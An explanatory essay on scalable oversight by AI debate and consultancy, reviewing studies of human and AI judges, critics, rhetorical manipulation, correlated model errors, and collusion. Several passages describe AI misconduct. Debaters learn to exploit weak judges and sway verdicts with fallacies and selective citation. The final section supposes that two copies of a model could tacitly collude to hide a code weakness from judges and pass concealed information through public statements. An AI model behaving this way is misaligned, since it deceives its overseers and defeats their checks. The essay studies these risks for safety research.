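People tended to believe the consultant whether the consultant was right or wrong. They judged more accurately with a correct consultant than with two debaters, so debate did better overall only because the consultant was wrong about half the time. If people had reacted the same way to a consultant who was right more often, the two methods would have tied once the consultant was right about 70 percent of the time. Many AI systems are right more often than that on ordinary questions. Debate is therefore most valuable when the judge has little idea whether the system is reliable, or when the system might be trying to deceive.

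Some researchers now use a harder comparison called open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chose. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) showed how difficult this is to beat. In the study, 106 freelancers were given questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75 percent of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

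The group with suggestions got 73 percent right and the other group got 74 percent, about what both would have scored by accepting every answer. Their research also made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Many found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as support for it. The suggestions were not very good. Experts thought that when GPT-4 was wrong, only 39 percent of them would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

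Recchia and colleagues tested debate only in a pilot with 192 people, which was smaller than their main study and used an older model. Some participants read one argument for each answer, which is about the simplest debate possible. They got 73 percent right, compared with 69 percent for people who only chatted with the model and 75 percent for the model alone. The researchers knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges do better than open consultancy with a leading AI model.

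### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, but used weaker AI models as judges instead of people. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, then argued for its solution. In the debates, a critic, another copy of the same model, also said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The judge could see the whole problem and decided whether the solution was right. The researchers knew the correct results, so they could score every verdict.

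They scored the judge using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are right. The table shows how often each model could solve the problems by itself and how many points the judge gained from having a critic.

| Task | Debater and critic | Judge | Debater solves (%) | Judge solves (%) | Gain from the critic |
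|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. (With simpler instructions for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points.) The debater solved more problems than its judge in every pairing, so that advantage is evidently not enough for the critic to help. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones in the three successful pairings but not in the other two, where the judge therefore had nothing to gain from listening to it.

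The judges also used the critic differently. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who heard a critic worked through the problem themselves at least 91 percent of the time. The smaller gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 percent of consultancies, but in only 16 to 31 percent of debates. After hearing a critic, it mostly summarised what each side had said. The critic seems to have replaced this judge's own checking, much as a second supplier led Pentagon officials to skip their cost reviews.

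The successful judges scored within 3 points of the critic. Hearing both sides was useful to them, but it did not make them better than the critic, and they may have relied mostly on its judgment. The experiment had only five pairings, and the two explanations held or failed together, so it can't show which one matters more.

In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time whether it read only the critic's first statement or the later rebuttals too. This fits poorly with the original proposal, in which the truth may emerge only after several replies. But the critic in this experiment was free to agree with the solution and had not been trained to win. An honest critic that has already given its best objection may have little to add. In the tanker protest, by contrast, cross-examination exposed a gap in the evaluators' knowledge.

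Further replies may help when the judge is very weak. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI systems learned from a judge's verdicts. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts stayed accurate longest when it heard an answer, a criticism and a reply. Leaving out the reply was less effective, and an answer alone was worst. With the normal judge, the reply brought no advantage.

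### People gained more than the AI judges did

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human and AI judges on the same debates. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. For each pair, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another argued for the false one. The researchers also arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

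Accuracy among human judges rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate. Among those who spoke to a consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no real change. This supports debate, but guessing would be right half the time, so people who had read a debate were still not very reliable. The 507 participants were split across five experiments, so each figure is based on fairly few people.

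The results for AI judges were mixed. When the researchers did not give them a false belief to start with, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that fall could be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so a debater defending the false statement had far more chances to talk them out of a correct answer than its opponent had to correct a mistake.

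Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best human result, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. In discussions among similar judges, those in the minority switched from the right answer to the wrong one more often than the reverse.

A weak judge may do better if the two systems try to settle their differences first. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants worked through their disagreements step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points, but lowered it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger judges. The result comes from a single pair of consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's explanation is that a weak judge can follow an agreed chain of steps more easily than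 a clever argument between opponents.

That is plausible, but it also removes much of the protection that a rival offers. If the two consultants agree on a mistake, neither will point it out to the judge. A buyer would rightly worry if two contractors met privately and then presented a joint estimate.

### Skilful arguments for the wrong side

Training a debater to win makes it more persuasive, which helps the judge only if it strengthens true arguments more than false ones. Khan and colleagues found that it did in debates where the debaters could quote a text. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when only one side uses rhetorical tricks.

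In one experiment, AI systems debated four detective stories with known culprits, arguing over whether the culprit or an innocent suspect was guilty. In some versions, one side used jargon, logical fallacies or longer speeches, or kept returning to the first impression it had created, while the other side's words stayed the same. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty.

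The tricks moved judgments by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The true effect could plausibly be between 3 and 14 points, and the study had too few readers to establish the effect of any single trick. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict and pushed no AI judge the other way, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. But training would select a debater's tricks in a similar way, since it rewards whatever works on the judge. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Wells and others in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

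Only 30 percent of the participants correctly identified which side was using tricks. They chose that side 48 percent of the time, while everyone else chose it 63 percent of the time. Participants who cited physical evidence for their decision were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. This fits the example of the empty list, because a reader can check physical evidence against the story. It doesn't prove that telling judges to look for such evidence would help, since better judges may look for it anyway.

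Speaking order mattered even more than the tricks. Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the side telling the truth spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. This problem is easier to fix than rhetoric, because researchers can run each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did.

A debater can also mislead without saying anything false or causing a wrong verdict. For example, a system that correctly defends a medical treatment might have 50 sound studies it could cite. If it always cites those from one company, the judge reaches the right verdict but also gains a better opinion of that company. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this mathematically. In their model, a debater can lean slightly in one direction in every round without reducing its chance of winning, and the information this conveys adds up. They suggest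 checking for a consistent lean across several rounds, which makes more work for the judge and limits only this kind of steering.

Contractors can be selective in the same way, as Boeing was when it pointed out only the errors that had hurt its own bid.

### Rivals with the same blind spots

Carro et al. and Elasky et al. both had copies of the same AI model debate each other. This makes sense, because evenly matched debaters cannot win just by being cleverer. But two copies have much more in common than Boeing and Northrop, since they learned from the same data in the same way. If one copy makes a mistake because of something it never learned, the other is unlikely to notice.

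Suppose a system gets 20 percent of its answers wrong. If a critic misses 20 percent of those errors, 4 percent of all answers will be wrong and unchallenged. If the critic shares so many of the system's blind spots that it misses 60 percent, the figure rises to 12 percent. The judge would see no disagreement over these answers in either case, so it could not tell the two situations apart. If the critic were ordered to object to every answer, it would probably attack the wrong part of those whose errors it had missed.

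Using a model from another company helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one set of tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed on errors slightly more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies, so the problem could get worse as models improve.

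Shared errors also weaken panels of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between any two judges' errors. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same one. It proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges that tend to make the same mistakes.

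These studies mostly measured separate answers or verdicts, and debate might reveal knowledge that a multiple-choice test does not. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic could catch many errors made by another copy of itself, because the models were better at checking solutions than at producing them. A critic with the same training can therefore still be useful, but the shared training makes an unchallenged answer weak evidence, like the two matching quotes from firms that both trusted the same new alloy.

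### Rivals that could cooperate

Debate carries less risk of collusion than a yearly contest for missile orders, in which both makers could profit from keeping prices high. Irving and colleagues note that one debater's gain is always the other's loss, so the best strategy stays the same even if the systems remember earlier debates.

The argument assumes that the systems' only goal is to win. Suppose both also aimed to keep judges from noticing a certain weakness in computer code, perhaps because either could use it later. Each could avoid mentioning the weakness and still win half its debates by arguing other points. Firms usually have to talk to each other or watch each other's bids to coordinate this way, but two copies of one model might do so without communicating, because each could expect the other to reason as it does.

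A developer can keep debaters from exchanging private messages, but each debater has to read what the other says to the judge. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can put extra information into those statements without hurting its chances of winning. They studied what the judge learns from this information, but an opponent could learn it too.

A developer that has two copies of one model debate each other should be cautious about treating them as independent rivals. The copies are a little like the two divisions of one company, Litton, that made the Tomahawk's navigation unit.
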